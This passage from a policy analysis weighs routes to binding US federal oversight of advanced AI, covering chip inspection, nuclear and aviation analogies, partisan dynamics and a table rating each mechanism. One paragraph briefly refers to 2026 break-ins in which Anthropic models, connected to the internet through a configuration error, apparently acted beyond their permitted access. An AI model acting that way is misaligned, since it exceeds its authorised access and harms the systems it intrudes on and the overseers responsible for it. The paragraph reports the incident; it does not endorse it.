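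Computer chips are the most promising thing to inspect because a few factories make the most advanced ones and training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them. Baker, one of the scholars in the review, argues that governments could make the problem no harder than ones arms inspectors have handled before if they focused on chips and developed inspection methods early. Others in the review note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that controls on chips come too late once a developer has released a model's files.

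An AI agreement would also lack the missile treaty's simplest advantage. The treaty's limit was zero, so finding a single missile proved cheating. Nobody proposes to abolish advanced chips, so an inspector who found a building full of them would still have to learn what they were computing. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than a promise to train safely, but the inspector would still need access to the computers' records, and each government would worry about exposing its secrets. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation found that the more complex the technology, the more trust two countries need before they share it.

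Critics cite such differences to argue against the nuclear analogy more broadly. Unlike a bomb, AI has uses throughout the economy, and governments do not agree on what it can do, as they did about the bomb after 1945. Hatz defends the comparison as more than a template for policy, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings from failures like the Baruch Plan, and makes bold proposals seem open to discussion. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but none of these uses requires the two cases to be alike, so it gives little help in predicting whether Trump and Xi would sign an agreement.

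The aviation analogy also has critics. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause to a part or a procedure, and the regulator can order a change. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI companies can't do this, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less often, without knowing exactly what went wrong. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 break-ins partly supports this. Anthropic found the configuration error that connected the models to the internet, but it could only describe how the models had reasoned, not point to a faulty part. Regulators could still order a model out of use, as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, but they might not know when it was safe to use again.

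Rivalry is not always a reason to reject oversight. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that manages AI accidents well could gain a lasting advantage over one that does not. If so, a leader could accept domestic safety rules without trusting Beijing. The paper's scenarios illustrate this but don't prove it, and Trump's officials have mostly treated speed as the advantage.

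### Would a sceptic's approval reassure his own side?

Voters trusted Reagan's treaty partly because they thought he was less likely than anyone to sign a bad one. If Trump proposed compulsory AI tests after calling fears of AI a hoax, Republicans could similarly infer that something must have alarmed him, because he has preferred voluntary measures at almost every step.

People might also see a new rule as a weapon against Anthropic or a favour to its competitors, because the administration blacklisted the company in February and restricted its models in June. Cowen and Sutter's condition, that people would agree if they knew the facts, is only partly met. Some Republicans doubt the danger, and a president who had seen secret test results might persuade them, but others oppose federal regulation regardless of the danger.

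Trump's supporters are also divided. Bannon and Sacks, for example, disagreed over vetting models. Since Republican voters seem about as worried as Democrats, Trump would mostly have to reassure donors, technology advisers and members of Congress, who have their own sources of information. We can learn little about that audience from experiments on voters and hypothetical presidents.

A leader sceptical of regulation might still get a law through Congress with fewer concessions. Kreps and colleagues found that a dovish president had to offer hawks military spending to win their support for a treaty. In AI, the equivalent concession could be pre-empting state laws. A Democratic president who wanted compulsory tests might have to displace many of those laws to win Republican votes, whereas Trump could displace fewer. But he may not want to, because he favours pre-emption for its own sake.

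The ratings below are judgements about how likely each mechanism is to bring binding federal oversight of advanced AI under conditions in late 2026.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Partial | Proposals are ready and small incidents drew a response, but a large accident may be hard to trace or come too late | Moderate |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Weak | The answer depends on a probability nobody can measure, and the administration gives benefits little weight | High |
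| Companies: one national rule | Strong | State laws are a real threat, and leading developers already accept federal tests, though they disagree about a power to stop releases | Moderate |
| Companies: a safer substitute | Weak | Customers can't easily recognise safer AI, and no rule makes them buy it | Moderate |
| Fear for markets | Weak | Customers and investors have not fled, so officials fear that rules will slow growth; an accident could reverse this | Moderate |
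| Electoral competition | Partial | Both parties' voters are worried, but Trump can't run again and no rival owns the issue | Low |
| Rivalry and verification | Weak | Inspectors could count chips but not copies of a model, and neither side has proposed a way to check | Moderate |
| A sceptic's credibility | Partial | Trump's approval would be surprising enough to carry weight, but his disputes with Anthropic invite suspicion | Low |
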